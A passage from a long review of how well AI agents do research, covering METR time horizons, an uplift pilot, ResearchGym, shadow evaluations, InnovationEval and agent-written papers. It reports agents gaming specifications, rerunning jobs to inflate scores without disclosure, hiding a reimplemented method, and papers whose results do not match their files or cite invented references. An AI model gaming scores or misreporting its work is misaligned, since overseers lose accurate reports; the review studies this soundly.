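METR's preferred explanation is that nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public and where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. The tasks involve optimising something, and the model seems to be especially good at such work. Another possibility is that the model had seen the public solutions during training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. If METR's explanation is right, the 12-hour figure was a fair result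 for the whole suite but depended heavily on a single kind of task.

If the slope stays at 0.60, cutting the horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to 7.2, lowers predicted success on an eight-hour task only from 56% to 48%. The curve is so shallow that small changes in success rates produce large changes in the horizon. An agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks is therefore a better guide to how it will do at that length than its horizon is.

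### The choice of curve

METR fits a logistic curve with a separate slope for each model, but the data don't require that choice. In its note, METR tries alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon, as we would expect if the standard curve is too flat.

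One way to choose between curves is to hide a family of tasks, fit each curve to the rest, and see how well it predicts the results on the hidden family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best in METR's comparison. By the note's figures, this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

METR has also made at least one clear mistake. Until March 3, 2026, its software included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. All of these changes are within the published confidence intervals, but those intervals can be wide, with one running from 5 to 66 hours.

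Nguyen and Fithian started from the shared slope and relaxed a different assumption, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their model allows the curve to bend, and it predicted results on hidden families even better. Horizon estimates changed most for older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range in which difficulty hardly rises with human time. Some of the new estimates were outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

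Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a measure of each model's overall ability from its results on every task, without converting it into minutes or hours. After they rescaled it to fit on METR's chart, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of how able models are at METR's tasks, even where the hours on the axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

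### Errors in the human times

The standard analysis treats each task's length as known exactly, but people vary widely in how long they take. Using tasks that several baseliners had completed, METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. When researchers estimate the length instead, 80% of their estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce the factor for measured times to about 1.6, but most of the longest tasks have no attempts to average.

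This noise probably makes the best models look better than they are. Suppose the suite lists a task at 25 hours, close to the maximum. Few tasks in the suite are really that long, so 25 hours is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. An agent that completes the task gets credit for 25 hours when the true length might be 12.

In one of two attempts to measure the effect, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%, but some stayed above eight hours, so the high figures don't depend entirely on a few badly overestimated tasks.

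In the other method, called SIMEX, METR added random errors of various sizes to the task lengths, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no errors. For Opus 4.6 this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. METR warns against relying on either figure because the effect of the added errors varied widely between simulations. Some left the horizon unchanged, and others more than doubled it.

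Another error works in the opposite direction, making tasks look shorter than they are. METR averages only the successful times, but people who fail are often those who would have taken longest. Suppose one of four baseliners finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in eight, and the other two give up after ten. METR would record a length of four hours, the geometric mean of two and eight. If the two who gave up had instead succeeded at ten hours, the geometric mean of all four times would have been 6.3 hours, and in reality they would have needed more than ten.

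In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for failed human attempts, which raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. METR's note suggests that correcting for noise would lower them by about as much, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low overall. The same analysis found that including uncertainty about human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If baseliners as a group differed in speed from the people METR has in mind by about as much as individuals typically differ from each other, all the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

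The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks makes all the models look better.

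Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned stronger baseliners to harder tasks, and the available data can't rule this out. If so, the hard tasks would take an average baseliner longer than the recorded times. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models, which depend most on those tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

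### Other people and other kinds of work

Even when time is measured perfectly, how long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this with a small set of coding jobs from METR's own projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. This matters for research because a scientist several years into a project is more like the maintainer.

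The trend can also depend on whose times are used. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source software projects. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that part of the gap comes from the benchmark's human times, which are estimates for someone who already knows the code well. If those estimates are especially low for the easy problems, weaker models get horizons that are too short, and later progress looks faster than it was.

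METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains outside software, but the horizons themselves differ greatly between domains. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so the same agent might have a horizon of days on one kind of task and minutes on another. Among tasks of the same length, agents also do worse on the messier ones.

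The measure may not work at all in some domains. METR found only a weak relation between how long people take to answer questions about videos and how difficult those questions are for AI, perhaps partly because a person has to watch a long video before answering even an easy question about it. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues also found a weak relation in 2026, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An evaluator could still rank agents on such work by how often they succeed, but saying that an agent can do eight hours of it would mean little.

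## What people and AI agents do with eight hours on a research task

Eight hours used to be close to the limit of what METR could measure. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Eight hours is still a convenient length for an experiment on people, and METR recently used it in one that measured how much a better AI model helps someone with a research engineering task.

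### Two models and one script

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Participants had eight hours of active working time and an AI model to help them. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

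The pilot's design avoids a problem that made an earlier METR study unreliable. METR used to compare developers' work with and without AI, and its first study found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second study, begun in August 2025, gave unreliable results, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The people who refused probably included many who benefited most from AI, so the study would have underestimated the benefit. METR (2026) suggested that shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, would help. In the pilot, everyone could use AI and nobody chose their own task. However, because the pilot compared two AI models, it can't show how fast people would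 have been without AI.

The figure of 1.8 compares the hours that two groups needed to reach the same result, not the quality of their results after the same number of hours. If people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast throughout, they would get as much done in eight hours as people with Opus 4.6 would in about 14.5. The benefit of those extra 6.5 hours depends on how quickly people run out of improvements. If each doubling of working time cuts the script's running time by 10%, the Fable 5 group's final script would take only about 9% less time to run than the other group's. If each doubling halves the running time, it would take 45% less.

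This was a first trial of the method, and METR published it as an unpolished note with less review than its research posts, so the direction of the result is more credible than the exact number.

### An illustration of the eight hours

In a hypothetical example of an eight-hour task, an engineer receives a fine-tuning script that takes 60 minutes to run. The processor spends 24 of those minutes waiting for data, 30 calculating, and 6 saving copies of the model. The engineer has to make the script as fast as possible without making the resulting model worse.

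| Hour | What the engineer does | Running time at the end of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the code, times a short run and finds out where the minutes go | 60 minutes |
| 2 | Prepares the data in advance so that the processor seldom waits for it | 40 minutes |
| 3 | Switches to faster, less precise arithmetic, and training breaks down | 40 minutes |
| 4 | Traces the fault to one layer of the model and restores full precision there | 26 minutes |
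| 5 | Processes more examples at once, which looks fine in a short run but gives a worse model in a full one, and undoes the change | 26 minutes |
| 6 | Packs short examples together to avoid processing blank space | 21 minutes |
| 7 | Writes custom code for the graphics processor, can't get it to work and drops it | 21 minutes |
| 8 | Saves only the final copy of the model, checks its quality in a full run and submits | 16 minutes |

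Much of the skill is in measuring before changing anything. The arithmetic took only 30 of the 60 minutes, so someone who started there could have saved at most 30 minutes, even with an infinitely fast processor. The engineer also does a good deal of debugging. All this fits in eight hours because a trial run takes only a few minutes, and timing it shows whether the last idea worked.

The work in hour five is the closest to research. A quick experiment gives a misleading result, and the engineer has to suspect this and spend time on a full run. In hour seven the engineer has to decide to give up, but the decision is easy because only an hour is left and there is a working script to fall back on.

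In the test, somebody else has already decided that the script should be faster. In a laboratory, the engineer might first ask how often the team runs it and whether the fine-tuned model is worth having. Saving 44 minutes is worth a day's work if the script runs every night, but not if it will run only twice more. The test gives no credit for asking either question, and a candidate who spent an hour on them would probably score lower.

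### What agents can do on their own

Like the fine-tuning job, METR's RE-Bench tasks are mostly optimisation problems, and five of them are in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Opus 4.5 already passed one of them on every attempt. METR gives these success rates for the other four:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a model to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | 25% | 100% |
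| Working out the best model size from small trial runs | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding, the part that turns words into numbers | 50% | 100% |

The average success rate rises from 25% to about 97%, and METR added the two models to its chart only nine weeks apart. Part of the jump may come from the pass mark, which is the average human score. If that score were 0.60, an agent that always scored 0.58 would have a success rate of 0%, and one that always scored 0.62 would have 100%, so a small improvement in the work can look like a large gain in ability. Each task also had only about eight attempts, so a single attempt can change its success rate by 12 percentage points or more.

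Still, Opus 4.6 was the weaker of the two models in the fine-tuning pilot, and on these four tasks it almost always did at least as well as an average person given a day. It's therefore unclear how much the people in the pilot were contributing. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing a model's results alone with its results when working with a person. If the model alone does as well as the pair, the person is adding nothing on that kind of task. The 1.8 figure can't show how much people contributed, because it compares two groups of pairs. Fable 5 might have made people more productive, or it might have done more of the work itself.

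Other tests show that agents can do similar work without help. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 had to shorten the time needed to train a neural network to 94% accuracy on a standard set of small images, using a single graphics processor. Fable was state of the art at both the task and specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task in a way its designer didn't intend. This is easy to do in speed tasks because there are many ways to finish early by skipping something that matters. Noticing such shortcuts may be one of the more useful things a person can still do when working with an agent.

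METR now uses Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of a strong result on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, so it did not treat excellent performance on one bounded task as proof that an agent could do the rest of a researcher's job.

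### When the agent has to supply the idea

Making a script faster mostly calls for known techniques. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a new method and show that it works. From 1,387 papers that leading AI conferences had highlighted in 2025, the researchers chose five with objective scoring and modest computing needs. For each, they kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods that the paper had tried to beat, but removed the paper's own method, which the agent had to replace with a new one. The agent could search the web and the scientific literature, but a filter blocked the original paper.

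This is closer to research than RE-Bench is, and cheaper to run, but the tasks are still bounded. The agent starts with the question, the measure of success and the scores to beat, and it can assume that a better method exists.

An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best older method in only one of the 15 attempts, and on average completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, such as testing its method on another dataset. The table gives scores on the main sub-tasks as a fraction of the score of the paper's own method.

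| Task | Best older method | Agent's average | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Splitting materials-science text into units for a model | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Matching images with captions | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Generating practice data for reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

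The agent's own method scored 0.94, which seems close to the human result but is lower than the 0.99 scored by a method in its starting files. The agent's one success was mixed. It beat the paper's method on one of that task's two measures, 0.589 to 0.463, but on the other it scored 0.525, lower than both the paper's method (0.602) and the older one (0.573).

Scores levelled off after about nine hours, and more time did not help. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. They think it was losing track of what it had already done as its record of the work grew. In another experiment, an agent started three training jobs in parallel, assumed from their empty logs that they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Another agent checked a stalled job more than 55 times without noticing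 that nothing was happening. A rule such as "be more patient" would have prevented the first mistake but made the second worse.

Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the missing method to find out whether it lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. The agent still didn't beat the older methods, and the researchers conclude that execution was the bigger obstacle. On the reinforcement learning task, for example, the agent's plan showed that it understood the hint, but its program never generated any practice data.

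The hints may have helped more than this suggests. Hinted runs averaged 0.53 of the paper's score, compared with 0.39 for ordinary runs, and completed 56% of the sub-tasks. But there was only roughly one hinted run per task, so the difference could be luck. Weak execution also makes it hard to measure the quality of an agent's ideas, because an agent that can't carry out a good idea will score poorly whether or not it could have found one.

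The task about learning without forgetting gives more direct evidence that the ideas were narrow. In more than 20 runs, every method trained small add-on components and penalised changes to whatever mattered for earlier categories. The methods had different names but were nearly interchangeable. Agents tended to settle on an approach early, often one suggested by the older code they were working with, and seldom searched the literature for alternatives even though the instructions encouraged it.

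All these models are older than Opus 4.6, so the scores may be a poor guide to the best agents today. GPT-5.2-Codex, with 24 hours and $20, scored 0.62, above the GPT-5 agent's average. In METR's own test, Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) used Sunlight and the speedrun to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, but relied more on information that Anthropic supplied.

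### Newcomers and people who know the project

Like METR's baseliners, nearly everyone who takes a test like these is new to the project. METR points out that professionals normally rely on earlier conversations, familiar code and unwritten knowledge.

Knowing a project saves reading time, but that probably isn't the only reason the maintainers in the comparison by Kwa and colleagues were at least five times as fast as the contractors. If it were, a contractor would have to spend at least 6.4 hours of an eight-hour job reading. People who know a project probably also try fewer approaches that fail.

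In the invented example, the script's author would know that the script spends 24 minutes waiting for data. The author might also remember that a colleague tried larger batches last spring and got a worse model, and that custom code never works on that machine. With this knowledge, the author could skip hours one, five and seven, reducing the day to five hours. The author would also be most likely to know whether a faster script was worth having.

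A benchmark that compares agents with newcomers probably makes the agents look better than they are, because they can read unfamiliar code much faster than people can. The same agent would have less of an advantage over an experienced member of the team. METR's finding that early AI tools slowed experienced developers down by about 20% is consistent with this, but the tools have improved too much since then for that figure to be a guide to current ones.

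Two hours of getting oriented take up a quarter of an eight-hour test, but only 1% of a five-week project. A short test therefore rewards people and agents who learn an unfamiliar project quickly. In a longer project, most of the knowledge that matters comes from the researcher's own earlier experiments, including the failed ones. The ResearchGym agent seemed to have trouble keeping track of its earlier experiments after nine hours.

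## How AI agents fare over several days on open research questions

The ResearchGym agents stopped improving after about nine hours, but each had only $10 of model use. In 2026, two groups gave newer agents budgets of thousands of dollars. One group asked for a paper on an open question within six days, and the other asked for a new way of training AI models. The agents handled most of the engineering, but in both trials their results fell well short of what human researchers had achieved.

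### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows a study that people have carried out but not yet made public. The agent can't look up the answer, and the people who grade its work have already spent months on the same question.

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was whether a language model's "persona" can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other, from the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change in harmless ways.

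Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 for model use, credits for graphics processors (GPUs), and web access, and could delegate work to subagents. The original deadline was 120 hours. Both agents submitted drafts that they rated below the standard for acceptance, along with lists of what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours.

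| | Persona paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' score, from 1 to 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Hours until the agent stopped looking for other approaches | 5 | 14 |
| Share of the model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the human paper | 52 | 69 |

David Africa, an author of the human persona paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected to its main conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. It also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's outputs. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

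The agents handled the engineering better than expected. They ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU-hours with little help, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted before the runs that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. One agent worked out that four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing. The human reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so a lack of initial ideas doesn't explain the rejections.

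### What went wrong after the first ideas

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five ways the agents failed. One was poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires. The agents tested their ideas mainly on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented the results as substantial findings. The alarm agent used data with real-world changes only at the end, to corroborate conclusions it had already reached.

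The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. Each agent could send its paper to a subagent that saw only the finished document and reviewed it as a conference referee would. The subagents raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The alarm paper went through ten rounds of review and revision and got a "weak reject" every time. Each agent responded mostly by adding caveats, narrowing its claims and fixing minor points. Africa noticed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

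The agents were also poorly aware of their resources. They could check their remaining time and money at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use the whole budget. Yet one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learned from human data how much work fits into an hour. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, which a person can't do.

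The agents also followed their instructions less reliably as the run went on. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. One agent never used the credit it had been given for the best outside reviewing tool. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run the scaffold has to compress earlier material, and a rule from the first day may be lost by the fourth. A software fault that reset the agents' sessions may have made this worse. It occurred 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the persona run, but the two papers were about equally weak, so it probably wasn't the main cause.

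### Giving up on ideas and sticking with a project

The remaining failure, ineffective backtracking, is the most directly relevant to persistence. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. A quick test of the first gave some positive results, so the agent disregarded the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then spent more than 100 hours on a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been asked for was impossible.

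Six failed quick tests are weak evidence against the approaches tested. Suppose that two of the six approaches would work if developed properly, and that a quick test on a small dataset detects a working approach 30% of the time. The agent would reject both good approaches 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so weak tests tended to leave them with their least interesting ones.

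Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in pilot runs and tried to prevent it. They told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run but later ignored them.

Researchers need to persist with an aim while staying flexible about the approach, but these agents dropped aims after one weak test and then kept an approach through repeated rejections. They did work hard; the persona agent, for example, repeated its negative finding on several larger models. They would have scored high on any measure of persistence that counts hours worked or experiments run.

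The persona agent did some things a good researcher would do. It tested a rival method so thoroughly that the result overturned its own paper's main claim. In the extra 24 hours, it also spent nine hours on a large test of a new method, which failed. It then recorded the negative result and ended the project.

The trial's design may have contributed. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report failure instead, so the alarm agent's negative paper might have been a reasonable response to an awkward demand. The collaborators disagree about whether the underlying cause was a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of a conclusion once the agents had reached it.

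If the second group is right, making an agent forget its earlier work might help. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Zaharia, 2026) reports some support for this. As agents accumulated a history of attempts, they made fewer and smaller changes, and extra budget soon stopped helping. The researchers periodically wiped the agents' sessions and the record of earlier candidates, then restarted from the best candidate so far. On four tasks, including speeding up low-level code and training models, this improved results by up to 15% compared with agents working in parallel and up to 39% compared with a single agent.

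All four tasks had a score, so the best candidate was easy to identify. On an open question, an agent has to judge which draft, if any, is worth keeping. The agents in the shadow evaluations could also start over by using subagents with no record of the failed attempts. They routinely used subagents for other jobs but rarely for this. A scaffold could force restarts on a schedule, but an agent that can't tell when its approach has failed would sometimes discard good work.

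Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made a different budgeting mistake. It spent most of its $3,000 testing hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when little money was left. The money ran out after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours still available. The agent found a real-world dataset to work with, but despite its longer search for ideas, its experiments were still too small and it made no novel contribution.

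### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a numerical score instead of human graders. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agent has to invent a technique for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. The agent is given a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI then compares the agent's improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human paper in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

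GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI gave them no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 16 days on a machine with eight GPUs. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. If the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, for instance, Sol's would have scored 53.5. But Sol's method made training significantly slower. If each training step takes 1.5 times as long, a run completes only 200 steps in the time a normal run completes 300. Comparing the two after the same number of steps ignores this slowdown, which matters to a laboratory with a fixed supply of GPUs. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores at similar training times. They also counted only the part of Sol's method that the task's rules allowed. That left 15% of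 SDPO's gain, or a score of 51.5 in the example, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol already knew.

Some of the improvement they excluded came from luck. Both models reran nearly identical training jobs and kept the best results. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will average about 1.2 points above the mean and the best of ten about 1.5, even if the method hasn't improved. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the underlying model may be capable of better results.

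By the time Epoch AI finished its analysis, developers had released models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models no longer had to find the idea, but still didn't match the human result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which its write-up didn't mention. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short of the human result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

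Fable 5.1's attempt is unusually clear evidence about persistence because SDPO is known to work, whereas nobody knows whether the ideas that agents dropped in the shadow evaluations would have worked. Fable 5.1 was therefore wrong to abandon SDPO, at least if it had the time and computing power to continue. An agent that gets a negative result has to decide whether the idea is bad or the implementation is faulty, and Fable 5.1 seems to have blamed the idea.

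This also helps explain why studies appear to disagree about whether ideas or execution hold agents back. Owen and Bye conclude that execution remains a bottleneck, as Garikaparthi and colleagues did when their agent failed despite a hint about the missing method. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found that the agents could do all the engineering. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of 56 tasks that 42 physicists drew from their own research, attributes leading agents' failures mainly to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition rather than execution errors.

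These findings are easier to reconcile if "execution" covers two skills. The first is getting code to run, which recent agents do well. The second, which is closer to research taste, is designing an experiment that would show whether an idea works and correctly interpreting a disappointing result. Agents seem to be much worse at this second skill.

### Papers that look finished

Another way to test agents is to have them write a whole paper and see whether a conference would accept it. The best-known success is the AI Scientist, a system built by Sakana that produces ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. In 2025, three papers written by its second version went through blind review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed in advance.

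This was the first paper written entirely by AI to pass peer review at such a workshop, but the standard was fairly low, with 70% of submissions accepted. At that rate, we would expect about two of three typical papers to get in. Three typical papers would do no better than the AI Scientist's about one time in five, so the system could be average for the workshop or well below it.

Acceptances at the main conferences are harder to interpret. The company Intology reported in 2025 that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many machine-written papers and announce only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the results suggested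 that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if another committee had reviewed them.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem by evaluating every paper their agents wrote. Three agents each made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, producing 117 papers for about $9 each. The agents chose their own ideas within each area, so they did more of the problem selection than the agents in the shadow evaluations. They also had much less time, with average runs of 4 to 13 hours.

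An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave an average of 5.59 to human papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to human papers that ICLR had rejected. The reviewer was poor at telling good papers from bad, since it scored the two ICLR groups only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart. Its scores are therefore weak evidence that Claude Code is level with human researchers.

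Zhang and colleagues then had AI reviewers examine the code and logs as well as the manuscript. Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points, and the average for Codex running GPT-5.4 fell by 0.42. Two of the researchers also checked by hand whether each paper's numbers matched the output files and whether its references existed.

| Agent | Average time per paper | Papers whose results didn't match the files | Papers with invented references |
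|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 6.8 hours | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 13.0 hours | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.1 hours | 77% | 72% |

None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. Codex, the most honest agent, rarely made anything up, but many of its papers were pilot studies too small to support much of a conclusion. Kimi Code often described an ambitious system, then tested only part of it or reported results that its experiments hadn't produced. An employer could presumably fix Codex's problem more easily, since a small study that is reported accurately can be rerun with more data.

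Honesty may depend on the task as well as the agent. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case, as its instructions required. In the rerun, Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. But in InnovationEval, the same model inflated its score and didn't mention the reruns.

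One plausible reason is that the model had a score to beat in InnovationEval and could raise its own score by luck. A conference paper has no target score, and an honest negative result is at least acceptable to submit. If so, automatically scored benchmarks may encourage more misreporting than open-ended research does. But this comparison is based on a single run in each setting, and the scaffolds and instructions also differed.

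### How far to trust these results

The shadow evaluations covered only two papers, with five runs in total, including two pilots. The same faults appeared in all five runs, so they were probably not accidents, but it is less clear how common they would be in other kinds of research. Both papers needed a novel method, and an agent might do much better on a question that needs careful measurement and little invention.

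The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had written their own on the same questions, so they might have marked down an approach because it wasn't theirs. The core team was not neutral either. Its members acknowledge in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI, and according to the paper, some of them doubt that it will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. But some of the faults don't depend on anyone's taste. The papers broke the page limit, the alarm worked poorly on real data, and the agents' own reviewers rejected the drafts. The rejections are weaker evidence, since those reviewers never saw a good paper and might reject everything.

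A more serious problem is the lack of a fair human comparison. The original authors worked for months, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days. That researcher's paper might well be rejected too, since ICLR rejects about two-thirds of the papers people submit. However, both agents left most of their model budget unspent, and the reviewers complained more about the choice of experiments than their number.

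InnovationEval has a similar problem because its only target is SDPO, a method that worked well enough to be published. Many people who try to improve post-training presumably find nothing comparable. Achieving 15% of SDPO's gain is therefore a failure by the standard of a successful paper, but it might not be unusual for a human team with the same brief.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026) applies a similar idea to 48 papers. It deletes each paper's contribution from the accompanying code and asks the agent to outperform what was deleted. Each of 32 tasks had at least one successful run among the 12 agents tested, and the other 16 had none. This is much more encouraging than the result for SDPO, but the agents had more help. They could submit changes at any point and get a score back each time, so they knew immediately whether an idea had worked and had less need of the judgment that failed in the shadow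 evaluations.

Newer models have replaced the ones used in both trials, so any estimate of ability based on Opus 4.8 is probably out of date. Terminal-Bench-Science tests agents on 70 technical workflows that scientists took from their own research. When the benchmark was first released, Opus 4.8 completed 10.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 22.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had reached 68.1% by the autumn, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with more papers and better models.

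These workflows don't include defining the research question, however, and agents have made less progress on tests that require more judgment. FrontierML, from the startup Synthetic Sciences, gives an agent an open problem in machine learning, GPUs and 12 hours. The final evaluation is hidden, so the agent has to devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that none of five leading models reached the "high-performance" level on any of the 25 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *FrontierPhysics*, the best of 26 set-ups passed 46 of 168 runs, or 27%.

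On December 6, 2026, Meta and four universities released Mini-Frontier-Lab, the newest test and one of the hardest. Its 29 tasks cover the work of a laboratory, from training a language model to serving a finished assistant. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab*, reports that Fable 5.2 had the best record and met the standard of a human expert on 3.4% of its attempts. Work that falls short of that standard can still be useful, and the scores would probably be higher if the agents were compared with the newcomers that METR uses.

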